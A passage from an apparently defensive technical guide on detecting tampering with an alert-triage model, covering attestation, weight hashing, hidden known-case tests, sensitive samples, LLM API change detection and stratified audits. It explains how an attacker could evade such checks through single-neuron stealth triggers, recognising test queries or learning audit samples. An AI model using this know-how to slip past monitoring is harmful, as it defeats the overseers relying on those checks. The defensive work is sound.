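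A hardware enclave gives stronger evidence. Intel's version, TDX, isolates a virtual machine from other customers and from the cloud provider's management software. The processor measures the software that starts inside and signs the measurement with a protected key. This process, called attestation, lets a remote machine verify what is running. Someone who controls the host can refuse an attestation request but can't forge the signature.

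For models on GPUs, the protected area has to include the GPU. Spoczynski and Melara say their design will gain hardware attestation only with a newer extension, TDX Connect. According to Lin and colleagues, NVIDIA's own confidential computing mode assigns one or more whole GPUs to a single protected virtual machine. The organisation therefore loses the savings from sharing a card. Attestation at start-up doesn't cover later changes, so the program inside the enclave should keep hashing the weights and send signed results.

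Whatever runs the check, the result should go to an account that the server's administrators can't edit. A missing result should raise the same alarm as a wrong one, because otherwise an intruder can avoid detection by switching the check off.

### What to do in three common deployments

A small tree model on a dedicated server needs little special equipment. The team should use error-correcting memory, keep other people's programs off the machine and hash the model in memory before it classifies each incident or small batch. Ideally, the software that manages the virtual machine does the hashing. If a hash doesn't match, the team should save the contents of memory before reloading the trusted copy, because a change made only in memory leaves no other copy to examine. The main remaining risk is an administrator who controls both the server and the check, so a different person should control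 each.

The best protection for a shared GPU is to stop sharing it with anyone untrusted. If that costs too much, NVIDIA's partitioning feature, MIG, can give each customer separate memory channels on cards that support it. This keeps customers' data in separate memory banks and blocks the GPUHammer attack on another customer's model. The team should also follow NVIDIA's advice on ECC and IOMMU isolation, and hash the weights in GPU memory every hour.

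The risk also depends on the card. GPUThor found no bit flips on the cards it tested with HBM or GDDR6X memory, or on newer cards with GDDR6, though a different hammering pattern might work on them. A card with only one customer can still be at risk because, as The Next Web points out, downloaded models and software packages can run untrusted code on it. The researchers set 15 November 2026 as the release date for their attack code, so owners of the four affected cards shouldn't wait for new hardware before acting.

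An attacker may have physical access to an edge device, such as a box at a customer's site that filters alerts before sending them on. *BARE-AI* lists lasers and electromagnetic interference among the ways to alter such a device's memory. Hashing every layer in the style of HASHTAG needs little enough computation for a small processor and would catch many faults, provided the device keeps its secrets in protected storage. The central service should require the device to send regular signed reports and to forward a random share of the alerts it closes, since someone who can open the box may eventually learn to forge the reports.

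## Test the live service with known cases

A known-case test sends the live service incidents whose correct scores are on record and compares its answers with that record. The correct score is the one the approved model gives, even if a person would judge the incident differently. Computing a digest requires access to the files or the memory, but this test requires only the ability to submit an incident, so a customer can run it against a supplier's service. The test also covers the path from incident to verdict, so a changed label map or threshold can make the service fail, as changed weights can.

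Faults along that path, outside the weights, do reach users. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions three occasions in 2025 when altered standing instructions went live in Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. Grok's developer blamed rogue employees for two of them. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions a fault in Anthropic's serving software that went undetected for weeks and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

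### Build the set category by category

A test can only reveal changes to the kinds of incident it contains, so the set needs a group of cases from every source category. In the running example, that means 50 groups. Most cases in each group should be incidents that deserved escalation and that the approved model escalated. Each group should also include a few harmless incidents that the approved model closed, to reveal an attempt to flood the queue.

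The cases should also cover a range of scores. If an edit lowers T's raw scores by 3, it hides an incident that originally scored 2.2, but one that scored 5 still scores 2, a probability of 0.88. A set of obvious cases could pass while the classifier misses most T incidents.

The team needs to split large categories further by customer, site or detector version, in case the tampering affects only one customer, site or version. Rare categories may have too few past incidents, so the team may have to stage some, for instance by signing in to a test account from an unfamiliar place.

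To get the expected scores, the team runs each case through the trusted copy on a separate machine. This is harder with a design like Sophos' AACT, whose features depend on what analysts did recently, so the same alert may score differently next week even if nobody has touched the model. The team can submit a stored row of features, which tests the model but skips the feature code, or have the trusted copy score the same alert at the same moment, using the same recent counts.

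Test cases should enter through the ordinary interface and carry no mark that the classifier could read. The tester keeps a private list of the test cases' reference numbers and, after scoring, uses it to remove them from the queue, the training data and the counts. Otherwise, a batch of T cases would shift T's investigation rate.

If the service runs on several servers, each one needs its own test cases. Suppose one of ten servers has altered weights that miscategorise 90% of T incidents. A T case sent to a random server has a 9% chance of exposing the tampering, so 20 cases sent this way would miss it 15% of the time. Sending two of the 20 cases to each server would expose it 99% of the time.

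Nobody who can change the model should be able to read the cases or edit the recorded scores. An attacker who knows the cases can test a tampered model on them before installing it, and one who can edit the scores can make them match the tampered model's results. The security or audit department should probably hold the cases, rather than the data scientists.

### Scores reveal more than verdicts

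The toy edit to a network's last layer lowered the scores of incidents from three categories, but with a threshold of 0.5, only the T incident's verdict changed. Someone who compares scores would notice all three changes, so they could spot a problem even if the test set had no T cases.

*VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018) measured how much the extra detail helps. It tested a face-recognition network that contained a planted trigger, using a single image designed to be sensitive to changes in the weights. The image exposed the change 94.1% of the time when the network returned only its best guess, and every time when it returned either its three best guesses or a probability for every face to two decimal places.

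Rounding the probabilities can remove most of this advantage. In the paper's traffic-sign network, most probabilities rounded to zero, and checking them as well as the label raised detection only from 87.7% to 88.8%. Many triage scores lie close to 0 or 1, so the test should record the raw score if the service makes it available.

### Let measured noise set the tolerance

A tree model adds up a short list of numbers in a fixed order. With the same software and type of processor, it should return exactly the same score for the same case each time, so any difference is worth investigating.

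Neural networks on graphics processors are less consistent. A computer rounds after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and the order of additions often depends on how many requests the processor is handling at once. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports results for one input at 12 batch sizes between 1 and 64. With a standard library, 11 of the 12 sizes gave a different result from a single request, on every card. The paper's own software gave identical results at every size but ran a few per cent slower.

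Matching the software may not be enough either. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) cites NVIDIA's warning that no routine in its neural-network library guarantees bit-identical results across processor generations. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) points out that two programs can each give the same output on every run and still disagree with each other.

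Karvonen and colleagues propose measuring the harmless differences first. The verifier runs the approved model on trusted hardware, in every configuration the service is allowed to use, and then flags only results outside the observed range. A triage team might run each case 100 times on each approved configuration. If a case's raw score never varies by more than 0.01, a tolerance of 0.02 is reasonable.

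Allowing for more configurations makes the test less sensitive. For one of their three models, the basic test reliably detected the smallest changes when the verifier's hardware and software matched the provider's, but it could not detect them after they pooled results from two types of processor. Using a different serving program for that model made about as much difference as deliberately reducing numerical precision, and they left that program out of the tolerance.

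A tolerance is less dangerous here than when comparing quantised files, where many tiny edits can add up to a large effect. A score already includes the combined effect of every edit. If a T case's raw score stays within 0.02 of the recorded score, its verdict can have changed only if the recorded score was within 0.02 of the threshold.

### How many cases are enough

If a team tests *n* randomly drawn incidents that belong in a category and all of them pass, it can be 95% confident that the classifier misses less than about 3/*n* of such incidents. If tampering makes the classifier miss a fraction *p* of them, the chance that all *n* pass is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n* because ln 0.05 is close to −3. Twenty clean results give a limit of about 15%, and 300 give a limit of about 1%.

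| Share of T's deserving incidents hidden | Chance that 20 cases all pass | Cases needed for a 95% chance of a failure |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | practically zero | 2 |
| 50% | one in a million | 5 |
| 20% | 1.2% | 14 |
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 |

The first row covers the tampering in the running example, which 20 cases would almost surely expose. But 20 cases would have more than a one-in-three chance of missing tampering confined to a random 5% of T. Since T has only 200 deserving incidents a month, collecting the 299 cases in the last row would take about six weeks.

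Testing 20 new cases each week improves these odds. After four weeks the team has tested 80 cases, and the chance of missing the 5% edit has fallen to 1.7%. Repeating the same 20 cases doesn't improve them, because cases the edit doesn't affect will pass every time.

If the tampering follows a known dividing line, such as customer, a few test cases chosen along that line detect it better than many random ones. For example, if an edit hides 27 of the 30 incidents from one customer that deserve T, twenty random T cases would all pass about 5.5% of the time, while three T cases from that customer would all pass only 0.1% of the time.

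Comparing scores usually also improves the odds of detection, because *p* then includes every incident whose score changes by more than the tolerance. A neural-network edit that hides 5% of T may shift the scores of nearly all T incidents, in which case one or two test cases are enough. Comparing scores helps less with a tree model, where an edit to a few leaves changes the scores of only the incidents that reach them.

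Twenty cases for each of 50 categories makes 1,000 cases, and sending them once a week adds about 4% to the service's workload. The team can also send a shorter set, with two cases per category, to every server after each restart and deployment, and at random times in between. With this many comparisons, noise will occasionally exceed the tolerance, so the team should resend any failed case and have the trusted copy score it too. Altered weights usually give the same wrong score again, whereas noise changes the score between attempts.

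### Sensitive samples

In 2018, He and colleagues addressed a harder problem, in which the customer of a cloud service wants to detect tampering with very few queries and doesn't know what an attacker might have changed. They searched for inputs whose outputs change as much as possible in response to any small change in the weights.

If the weights *W* change by a small amount Δ, the output for an input *x* changes by roughly the gradient multiplied by Δ. The gradient lists how fast the output moves as each weight moves. The customer doesn't know Δ, so the search looks for the input with the largest gradient overall:

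find the *x* that maximises ‖∂*f*(*W*, *x*)/∂*W*‖²

The search starts from a real photograph and adjusts the pixels step by step to increase this quantity. It keeps every pixel within the valid range and stops before the picture looks unnatural. One image may not be enough, because a unit that outputs zero for that image hides any change to the weights it feeds into. A second step therefore picks a few images that together activate as many units as possible. In one example, ten images activated 3,296 of 4,096 units.

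One of their tests resembles the loss of category T. An attacker had retrained a traffic-sign network so that it misread 98.6% of stop signs but still recognised other signs. Using only the network's top-ranked label, two sensitive samples detected this in more than 99.9% of trials, compared with 10.6% for two ordinary images. With the face-recognition network, two sensitive samples detected the tampering in 99.8% of trials. They found no false alarms, but their networks gave repeatable results, and networks running on a busy graphics processor may not.

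The figure for ordinary images is low because the test images were chosen without regard to category. The network classified more than 40 kinds of sign, so two random pictures seldom included a stop sign. A test set with one picture of each sign would have detected the attack about as reliably as the sensitive samples did.

The toy edit shows why the test set needs cases from every category. In the last layer, the gradient of the raw score with respect to the weights *w* is the incident's features. Their squares add up to 1.01 for the T incident and 2.11 for the unrelated one, so a search for general sensitivity would select the unrelated incident. Yet the edit that hid T moved that incident's raw score by only 0.3, compared with 3.0 for the T incident. A triage team should therefore add sensitive samples to the cases from each category.

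They also suit images better than incidents, because the text of a report can't be changed by half a per cent. Tree models have no gradient to follow, so Zhao, Lao and Li (2022), in *Integrity Authentication in Tree Models*, instead searched for inputs on which the two leading classes were nearly tied. They then adjusted a few leaf values so that about 20 secret inputs produced a chosen pattern of labels. Adding or removing rounds of trees changed between 25% and 75% of those labels.

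The method is sensitive to retraining, but the experiments did not include an edit to a few leaves, which is how someone would more likely hide T. A secret input that reaches none of the edited leaves would give the same answer as before. The method also alters the approved model slightly, so the team has to apply it before signing the model. If the service returns full scores, comparing those is simpler.

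### Language models behind an interface

A language model picks each token (a word or part of a word) from a list of candidates, each with a probability. Some services report the logarithms of the highest probabilities, which log-probability tracking uses to detect that a model has changed.

The method of Chauvin and colleagues sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token in reply. Ten queries make a sample. The values returned for each token vary because of noise, so the test averages them and measures how far the averages have moved from those in the reference sample. It then pools the two samples, splits them at random many times, and counts how often a random split gives a difference at least as large. If this rarely happens, the model has probably changed.

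The test was tried on 290 modified versions of five models. Given a changed and an unchanged model, it scored the changed one as more different about 92% of the time (an AUC of 0.915). It could detect a single step of further training on one conversation. At the prices used in the study, running it every hour would cost 14 cents a year. Asking the model 100 algebra questions each hour instead would cost $332 a year, and this method did slightly worse, with an AUC of 0.878.

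False alarms are a bigger problem when a test runs every hour, because a 5% error rate would mean about 438 a year. To limit them, the researchers reported a change only if the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They monitored 189 public services for over four months and found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. They could not confirm how many were real because none of the providers they asked gave details.

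*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes to a model without log probabilities. Only 23% of the services the researchers could reach on one large marketplace reported them. At the lowest randomness setting, a model normally gives the same first token every time. For a few prompts, called border inputs, two tokens are so nearly tied that noise makes the answer vary. Even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie, and the model then gives the same token every time.

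The tester finds border inputs by sending many short prompts three times each and keeping those that get more than one answer. The tester then records 50 answers to each of five border inputs as a reference. Each later check takes 15 queries, three per input. This method detected modified versions of nine models with an AUC of 0.90, and 0.87 when the modification was a single training step. The best earlier method that uses only the answers reached 0.61 at a similar cost.

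With only three answers per input, two exactly tied tokens will produce matching answers by chance 2 × (1/2)³ = 25% of the time, which looks just like a broken tie. Ten answers reduce this to 0.2%. In the main tests, averaging over five inputs also helped. In live monitoring, a change counted only if the answers had been stable for at least four days before it and stayed different for at least four days after. Monitoring 53 services over 23 days revealed eight such changes, one of which matched a provider's public notice that it had replaced the model.

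Border inputs are not always available; a search of 131 services found them on 78%. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) notes that the tester may have to find new ones after each change, and proposes using a fixed set of prompts and accumulating evidence over time.

A triage team can use the same idea if its service returns only verdicts. Its border inputs are incidents that score very close to the threshold, and testing a few from each category will reveal weight edits too small to affect clearer cases.

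Neither method shows whether T is affected, and both also react to legitimate updates. They could also miss a narrow edit. The modifications in these tests mostly spread across the network, and nobody has tried the methods on an edit of about a dozen bits, like the one that changed Llama 3.1's answers. The top replies to "x" may be unrelated to the words "escalate" and "close", so a team that runs its own language model should track the probabilities of those two words on real incidents.

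### Changes that a fixed set can't show

A more basic objection to testing by query is that an attacker who can edit the network may be able to evade the test without ever seeing the owner's secret test inputs. In *The Feasibility and Inevitability of Stealth Attacks*, Tyukin, Higham and colleagues (2021) prove that, under certain conditions, changing a single neuron can with high probability leave every answer on the secret set unchanged and still produce the attacker's chosen answer to one trigger input.

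In their experiments, 13 of 20 attacks on a photograph classifier changed none of its answers on 1,000 secret images. They also attacked a network that reads digits, using a secret set of nearly 2,500 images. All 20 attacks succeeded when the attacker could add a neuron, and 17 of 20 succeeded when the attacker had to replace an existing one. Large networks have many neurons that do little. In the photograph classifier, the owner could remove any one of 85 of the 128 neurons in a late layer without changing any answer on the secret set.

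This result concerns one chosen input and doesn't carry over to a whole category. To hide category T, an attacker has to change the scores of ordinary T incidents, and the test set contains some of those. The objection is correct for triggers, however. Adding more or newer ordinary cases won't help, because none of them contains the trigger. Tyukin and colleagues recommend removing redundant neurons and hashing the network while it runs, which would detect the edit whatever the trigger is.

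A second objection is that a dishonest provider can often recognise sensitive test queries and treat them differently from ordinary traffic, as *The Fingerprinting Paradox* (Hoque, Riya and colleagues, 2026) found. Ordinary inputs remained useful in the same experiments. Averaged over the kinds of tampering tested, 221 of them would produce at least ten changed labels 95% of the time.

It is best to draw the known cases from real traffic and keep replacing them. Each week the tester takes recent incidents from every category, changes their dates and account names, and has the trusted copy score the edited versions. The tester then submits them among real incidents at irregular times. The cases need replacing because the service logs each one when it is first used, and anyone who reads those logs may work out which incidents were tests.

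Checking real incidents after the service has scored them avoids the problem. Karvonen and colleagues verify language models this way, by running a provider's finished answers through a trusted copy of the model. When both used the same random seed, over 98% of tokens matched if the provider was honest, and about 300 tokens were enough to detect a model whose weights had been rounded to four bits. Checking a finished answer is often three to five times faster than generating it.

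For triage, the service would write each incident's features and score to a log that the server's administrators can't edit. The tester chooses which incidents to rescore only after the verdicts are in, so there is no test query to recognise. Rescoring can also find triggers. If two of a month's 100,000 incidents contain a trigger, a random sample of 1,000 has only about a 2% chance of including at least one of them, but rescoring every incident would find both. A tree model is small enough to make that practical. A customer without a copy of the supplier's model can't rescore incidents and has to rely on submitted test cases.

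Even full rescoring can miss some incidents. If a detector stops raising T alerts, or a suppression rule removes them first, the classifier never scores them, but T cases submitted directly to it will still pass. Rescoring from logged features also repeats any error in the feature code. If the approved model already dismissed part of T, the trusted copy gives those incidents the same low scores, so only a person who reads closed incidents will find them.

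## Audit a sample of the incidents the model closed

In an audit, people read and reassess a random sample of closed incidents. The misses in each source category show whether the classifier is dismissing one kind of incident. The service in the running example closes about 70,000 incidents a month, more than twice as many as staff read in the ordinary queue. Auditing 1,000 of them adds only about 3% to the staff's reading.

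### The cause of a miss doesn't matter

An audit compares the model's verdicts with the incidents themselves, so it can detect a hidden category whether someone edited the weights, poisoned the training data, raised a threshold or broke the feature code. It can also find faults the approved model had from the start.

Election officials use the same principle. *A Declaration of Software Independence* (Jamroga, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) discusses voting systems in which no software change or error can alter the outcome undetectably. Officials can compare a random sample of paper ballots with the reported result. Proving that the counting software is correct would be extremely expensive, and they would still have to show that every machine ran the proven version. *RiLACS* (2021) lists configuration errors, bugs, human error and deliberate malfeasance as causes of a wrong result. A ballot audit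 can catch a wrong result from any of these causes, as long as the paper record is trustworthy.

The incident as the detector raised it is triage's equivalent of the paper ballot. The organisation should store each incident on arrival, before the feature code or the model processes it, in a log that the model's administrators can't edit. Otherwise an intruder could delete the closed T incidents or rewrite them to look harmless. The audit still can't find an incident that no detector raised.

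Jamroga and colleagues also warn that being able to detect an error doesn't mean anyone will look for it or act on it. They add that the original definition of software independence includes no penalty for false alarms, so a check that rejected every result would satisfy it. An audit therefore needs a fixed alarm rule with a known false-alarm rate.

### Draw the sample

A monthly audit has five steps:

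1. List every incident the service closed, grouped by source category.
2. Decide how many incidents to review in each category.
3. Draw that many at random from each, after the verdicts are final.
4. Give reviewers the original incident without the model's score or verdict.
5. Count the confirmed misses in each category and compare them with the alarm limit.

The categories have to come from the detector's record, not the model's own label. If the classifier also predicts incident types, a tampered version could label the 180 hidden T incidents as something else. If it spread them evenly over the other 49 categories, each would gain fewer than four misses on average, and T's miss rate would look normal.

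Reviewers shouldn't see the model's verdict because, as Bono's trial showed, analysts who see a false "harmless" verdict often accept it. The normal screen in AACT, the Sophos classifier, shows analysts a threat score from 0 to 10 and the features behind it. If only the audited incidents lacked a score, analysts could tell which ones were being audited, so the screen should hide every incident's score until the analyst has decided.

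Nobody who can alter the model should control the account that runs the random draw, because they could manipulate the audit if they knew which incidents it would cover. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to find scam advertisements, then ran the same searches and deleted the results before the regulators saw them. The paper also calculates that a provider who knows the 400 queries in a fairness audit can hide a one-percentage-point gap between two equally sized groups by changing two answers.

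In their remedy, the provider answers many more queries than the auditor needs, and encryption hides which answers the auditor retrieves. Triage allows a simpler solution, which also works for rescoring. The auditor draws the sample from the protected log after the verdicts are in. Suppose the auditor will read 20 closed T incidents, of which four or five are misses. Someone who sees the list in advance can pass the audit by reopening those few. Without the list, they would have to reopen nearly all 180 to be safe, which would undo the attack.

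### How AACT audits its closures

AACT sends analysts a sample of low-scoring alerts for later training, and this sample also serves as an audit. Sophos takes it before the alerts are closed, so a miss found this way is recent enough to act on. Turcotte and colleagues report that the results go into the dashboards that track the model's performance.

The audit uses disproportionate stratified sampling. The auditor samples each alert category (stratum) separately and takes the same number of closed incidents from each, however many alerts it produces. Under proportional sampling, a category with 0.1% of the closures would get only 0.1% of the reviews.

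AACT's false negative rate of 1.36% comes from this sample. Turcotte and colleagues equate it to less than one wrongly closed alert per customer per week. Later reports revealed the two security events that AACT missed altogether. The rate is low, but it averages thousands of categories, and one of them could have a far higher rate. Turcotte and colleagues also don't explain whether they corrected the average for the equal shares.

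A service that copies this scheme should run the sampling separately from the classifier, because an intruder who controls both could exempt T from review. The auditor should also check how many reviews each category received. If T had closures but no reviews, something is wrong with the sampling.

### Where to spend 1,000 reviews

Suppose the service has capacity for 1,000 reviews a month. Most alerts at Sophos get an analyst's label between 1 and 16 minutes after they arrive. If a review takes 8.5 minutes, the midpoint of that range, 1,000 reviews take about 142 hours, which is most of a full-time analyst's month.

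The simplest plan is to draw all 1,000 at random from everything the service closed. In a healthy month, 200 of 70,200 closures are misses, so the sample contains 2.85 on average. After the tampering, 376 of 70,376 are misses, and the average rises to 5.34. If the average is λ, the chance of finding exactly *k* misses is very nearly

e^(−λ) × λ^*k* / *k*!

For λ = 2.85, the probability of finding 7 or fewer misses is 99.1%, so an alarm set at 8 misses sounds falsely in about 0.9% of healthy months. For λ = 5.34, that probability is 83%, so the alarm has only a 17% chance of catching the tampering each month and would take about six months on average to do so.

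The alternative is to review 20 closures in each of the 50 categories. A healthy classifier closes about 626 T incidents a month, 4 of them misses. The tampered one closes 802, of which 180, or 22.4%, are misses. With an alarm at 2 misses, the calculation is:

- chance of no misses in 20 reviews: 0.776^20 = 0.6%
- chance of exactly one: 20 × 0.224 × 0.776^19 = 3.6%
- chance of two or more: 100% − 0.6% − 3.6% = 95.8%

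By the same calculation, the audit gives a false alarm for a healthy T 0.7% of the time. If the tampering also closes 160 more of T's harmless incidents, the misses are harder to find, but the audit still flags T 91% of the time.

Both plans take the same amount of review work. In the simple random sample, about 11 reviews are of incidents in T, and they find 2.6 misses on average, but the alarm counts these together with 2.8 misses from other categories. An alarm set to go off at 2 misses in any one category would already catch T about 72% of the time with that same sample. Stratifying also guarantees that T gets its 20 reviews.

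| What the change hides | Simple random sample, alarm at 8 | 20 reviews of T, alarm at 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing (healthy model) | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Two T incidents with a trigger | 0.9% | 1.5% |
| One customer's T incidents | 1.7% | 23% |
| Nearly all of T | 17% | 96% |

The audit is almost useless against a trigger that hides two incidents a month. It is also weak against a change that hides one customer's incidents, unless the audit samples that customer's incidents as a separate stratum.

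Reviewers can get a more precise error estimate from the same number of reviews by sampling some incidents more heavily than others. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) uses the model's scores to pick the cases most likely to be wrong. In a test on handwritten digits, 100 labels chosen this way gave an error estimate about nine times as efficient as a simple random sample.

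That works while the model's uncertainty is a good guide to its mistakes, but an attacker can make the model give T incidents confidently low scores. If the sampler is then a tenth as likely to pick a hidden T incident as any other closed one, the chance of catching T falls from 96% to about 11%. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro acknowledge that the gains can disappear when the scores are a poor guide to errors. If someone may have tampered with the model, the draw within each category should not depend on the score.

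*Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that instead uses earlier reviews to choose what to review next. On 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya, it measured the share of wrong labels to within two percentage points after a median of 603 reviews, compared with 4,021 for an earlier method. It sends reviewers to large groups whose labels are hard to predict. In triage, a long history of correct labels would make T look predictable, so the method would send reviewers elsewhere. A triage audit that uses this method should therefore keep a fixed minimum number of reviews for every category.

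Some categories deserve more than the minimum number of reviews because their errors do more harm. In the same data, a biodiversity score fell from 8.16 to 4.94 once experts had corrected the labels, and payments to landowners can depend on that score. Recording cattle as a lion inflates it far more than confusing two common species. Missed incidents also differ in how much harm they do, so the category for stolen administrator passwords should get more reviews than the one for printer faults.

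### Weight the categories back to an overall rate

Equal numbers of reviews give small categories too much influence on the total. To correct for this, the auditor scales each category's result up to its number of closures:

estimated misses = sum over categories of (closures × misses found ÷ reviews)

Suppose the audit of a tampered month samples 20 closures per category and finds 4 misses in T and 3 in the other categories combined. T had 802 closures, so its estimate is 802 × 4/20 = 160 misses. The other categories average about 1,420 closures each, so each miss found there represents about 1,420/20 = 71 misses. The three together represent 213, which brings the estimated total to 373. The true total is 376.

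Staff also found that 9,624 of the escalated incidents deserved escalation. The overall miss rate is therefore 373 / (373 + 9,624), or 3.7%. Without the sampling weights, 7 misses in 1,000 reviews would give an estimate of 493 misses and a rate of 4.9%.

This estimate was close partly by luck. Its standard error is about 140 misses, so another sample from the same month could easily have given 230 or 510. The overall rate is more useful when measured over a quarter or a year. The alarm for T should depend on T's own count.

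A team may want to show that the overall miss rate is below some limit, such as 3%. But misses adding up to 3% could be divided among the categories in many ways. Ottoboni, Stark and colleagues (2018) solve the same problem for elections in *Risk-Limiting Audits by Stratified Union-Intersection Tests of Elections (SUITE)*. Their method combines the evidence from all strata for each possible division of the errors. The audit can stop only when the evidence rules out even the division that fits the samples best.

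### Fifty categories, some of them tiny

With a 0.7% false alarm rate per category each month, 50 categories would produce at least one false alarm in 30% of months. The example service does better because its average category has only 4 misses among 1,420 closures, which gives a false alarm 0.15% of the time. Across all the categories, the chance is about 8% a month, or roughly one false alarm a year.

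Raising the limit to 3 misses would cut false alarms to about 0.2% of months, but the audit would catch T only 86% of the time. It is better to keep the limit at 2 and then draw 30 fresh closures from the suspicious category. If at least 2 of those are also misses, the team raises the alarm. This catches T about 95% of the time and gives a false alarm in fewer than one month in 1,000. In a healthy service, the second draw adds two or three reviews a month on average.

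Real services can have far more categories. Of AACT's 4,002 categories, the largest 2,246 accounted for 99.8% of the alerts over six months. The other 1,756 accounted for about 2,400 alerts, fewer than two each on average. With 1,000 reviews a month, such a service can't review even one alert per category in a month.

For a rare but dangerous category, the team can review every closure and carry the count over from month to month. Other small categories have to share a stratum. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro merge each very small stratum with the one whose median model score is closest. An audit for tampering should instead merge categories from the same detector, because an attacker changes the scores. Merging also makes a hidden category harder to detect. If T shared a stratum with nine average categories, misses would make up 1.6% of the merged stratum's closures, compared with 22% for T alone.

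### Reviewers make mistakes too

The calculations so far assume that reviewers are always right. *SIR-Bench* roughly estimates that experienced security analysts under time pressure typically recognise 85–90% of real incidents and correctly dismiss 70–80% of harmless ones.

The second figure would cause too many false alarms. If reviewers wrongly flag 20% of harmless incidents, they will flag about 4 of the 20 in a healthy T, and the alarm will sound in 94% of months. When a reviewer marks an incident "deserves escalation", it should therefore get a full investigation, and the audit should count it as a miss only if the investigation confirms it.

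Misses that reviewers read but overlook have a smaller effect on detection. The chance of catching T falls from 96% to 92% if reviewers recognise 85% of the misses they read, and to 77% if they recognise only 60%.

The lower figure is plausible because people overlook things they rarely see. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which making targets rarer raised the share that people missed from 10% to 30–40%. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* reports that professionals reading mammograms found certain cancers when half the cases had cancer, but missed the same ones when only 1% did. In a healthy audit, only about 3 closures in 1,000 deserve escalation. Searching an image is different from reading an incident report, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

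One remedy is to mix the audited incidents into the ordinary queue, where about a third of incidents deserve escalation. Each should go to a random position, since a place at the bottom would reveal its low score. The drawback is that analysts working through the queue are in a hurry.

Separate auditors have more time, but the closures they review need to include some incidents already known to deserve escalation. Adding 100 such incidents to the 1,000 closures raises the share that deserve escalation from 0.3% to about 9%. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with 102 students who searched for a letter T among Ls. The students found more of the real targets when the experimenters added known ones, and they still made few false reports. Airports similarly project images of weapons into X-rays of real bags.

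In a later experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit was largest for the kind that appeared most often among the known targets. A triage team should therefore take its known incidents from every category. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found, however, that inserted cases worked no better than having two people read each scan.

Known incidents also show how often the reviewers recognise an incident. If they recognise 85 of the 100, the team can divide the estimated number of misses by 0.85. Incidents that the model missed in the past work best for this, because those it escalated are probably easier to recognise.

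Reviewers can also disagree about what deserves escalation. In *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026), pairs of clinicians in one group agreed on 61% to 73% of alerts. Their kappa, a measure that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.23 and 0.45. Two people should therefore judge each suspected miss separately, and a third should settle disagreements. T's miss rate can jump when the reviewers change, even if the model stays the same, so new reviewers should first judge some old cases.

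Language models could do some of the reviewing, but a model shouldn't check its own work. When Tsegai and colleagues had an agent review its own triage decisions, it corrected 16 mistakes but changed 79 correct decisions to wrong ones. In their own design, a separate judge corrected 31 proposed decisions and didn't change any correct ones to wrong ones.

### Look every week without more false alarms

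A monthly test with a 0.7% false alarm rate has a 16% chance of at least one false alarm in T over two years. Retesting the accumulated results each month doesn't solve this. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated an ordinary test designed to give false alarms 10% of the time. The test kept to that rate when they ran it once on a sample of predetermined size, but the rate soon rose above 10% when they repeated the test as new data arrived.

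Their own method lets auditors check the error rate any number of times. It calculates an upper limit for the model's error rate before deployment and a lower limit for its error rate since then. It raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than a chosen tolerance. The lower limit is set low enough that the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm stays below a set level. The method also ignores changes in the incoming data that don't affect the error rate.

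The limits can be calculated in several ways, and one of the most sensitive in their tests treats the data as a series of bets. A simplified version for category T works as follows. The team decides that up to 1% of T's closures may be misses, a little above the healthy 0.64%. An evidence score starts at 1 and changes after each review:

- If the closure was right, multiply the score by 0.9.
- If it was a miss, multiply the score by 10.9.

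If exactly 1% of closures are misses, the average multiplier is 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 10.9 = 1, so the score stays the same on average. If fewer are misses, it falls on average. A theorem called Ville's inequality shows that such a score has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. The team can therefore raise the alarm at 100 and check the score as often as it likes.

Suppose the team reviews five T closures a week after the tampering, and the 4th, 9th, 13th and 20th turn out to be misses:

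| Reviews so far | Misses so far | Evidence score |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 1 | 7.2 |
| 10 | 2 | 51 |
| 13 | 3 | 452 |
| 15 | 3 | 366 |
| 20 | 4 | 2,616 |

The alarm sounds at the 13th review, in the third week. In general, three misses within the first 27 reviews are enough to trigger it, and the tampered T would produce them 96% of the time. The monthly test needed only two misses in 20 reviews, so being able to check the results any number of times requires a little more evidence. In a rare category with three closures, two misses bring the score to 107, which also triggers the alarm.

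The simple version is slow to detect tampering that starts late. Every month with 20 correct closures multiplies the score by 0.12, so after six such months it is about 0.000003. If tampering starts then, the score has to recover that whole loss before it can trigger an alarm. The remedy Podkopaev and Ramdas describe is to start new tests regularly and let the old ones continue. If the team starts one each month, the average wait for a false alarm in T is at least 100 months. To get the same guarantee for all 50 categories together, each score has to reach 5,000. In the example, one more miss within the next 17 reviews would raise the score to that level.

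The multipliers also determine which kinds of tampering the test finds quickly. The pair above suits a large rise in misses. If the change hides only one customer's T incidents, 4.6% of T's closures are misses, and the score barely grows. Multipliers of 0.97 and 3.97 work better in that case, though the test would typically take six or seven months at 20 reviews a month. The team can calculate a score with each pair and raise the alarm when the average of the two scores reaches the limit.

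### Late labels and scarce ones

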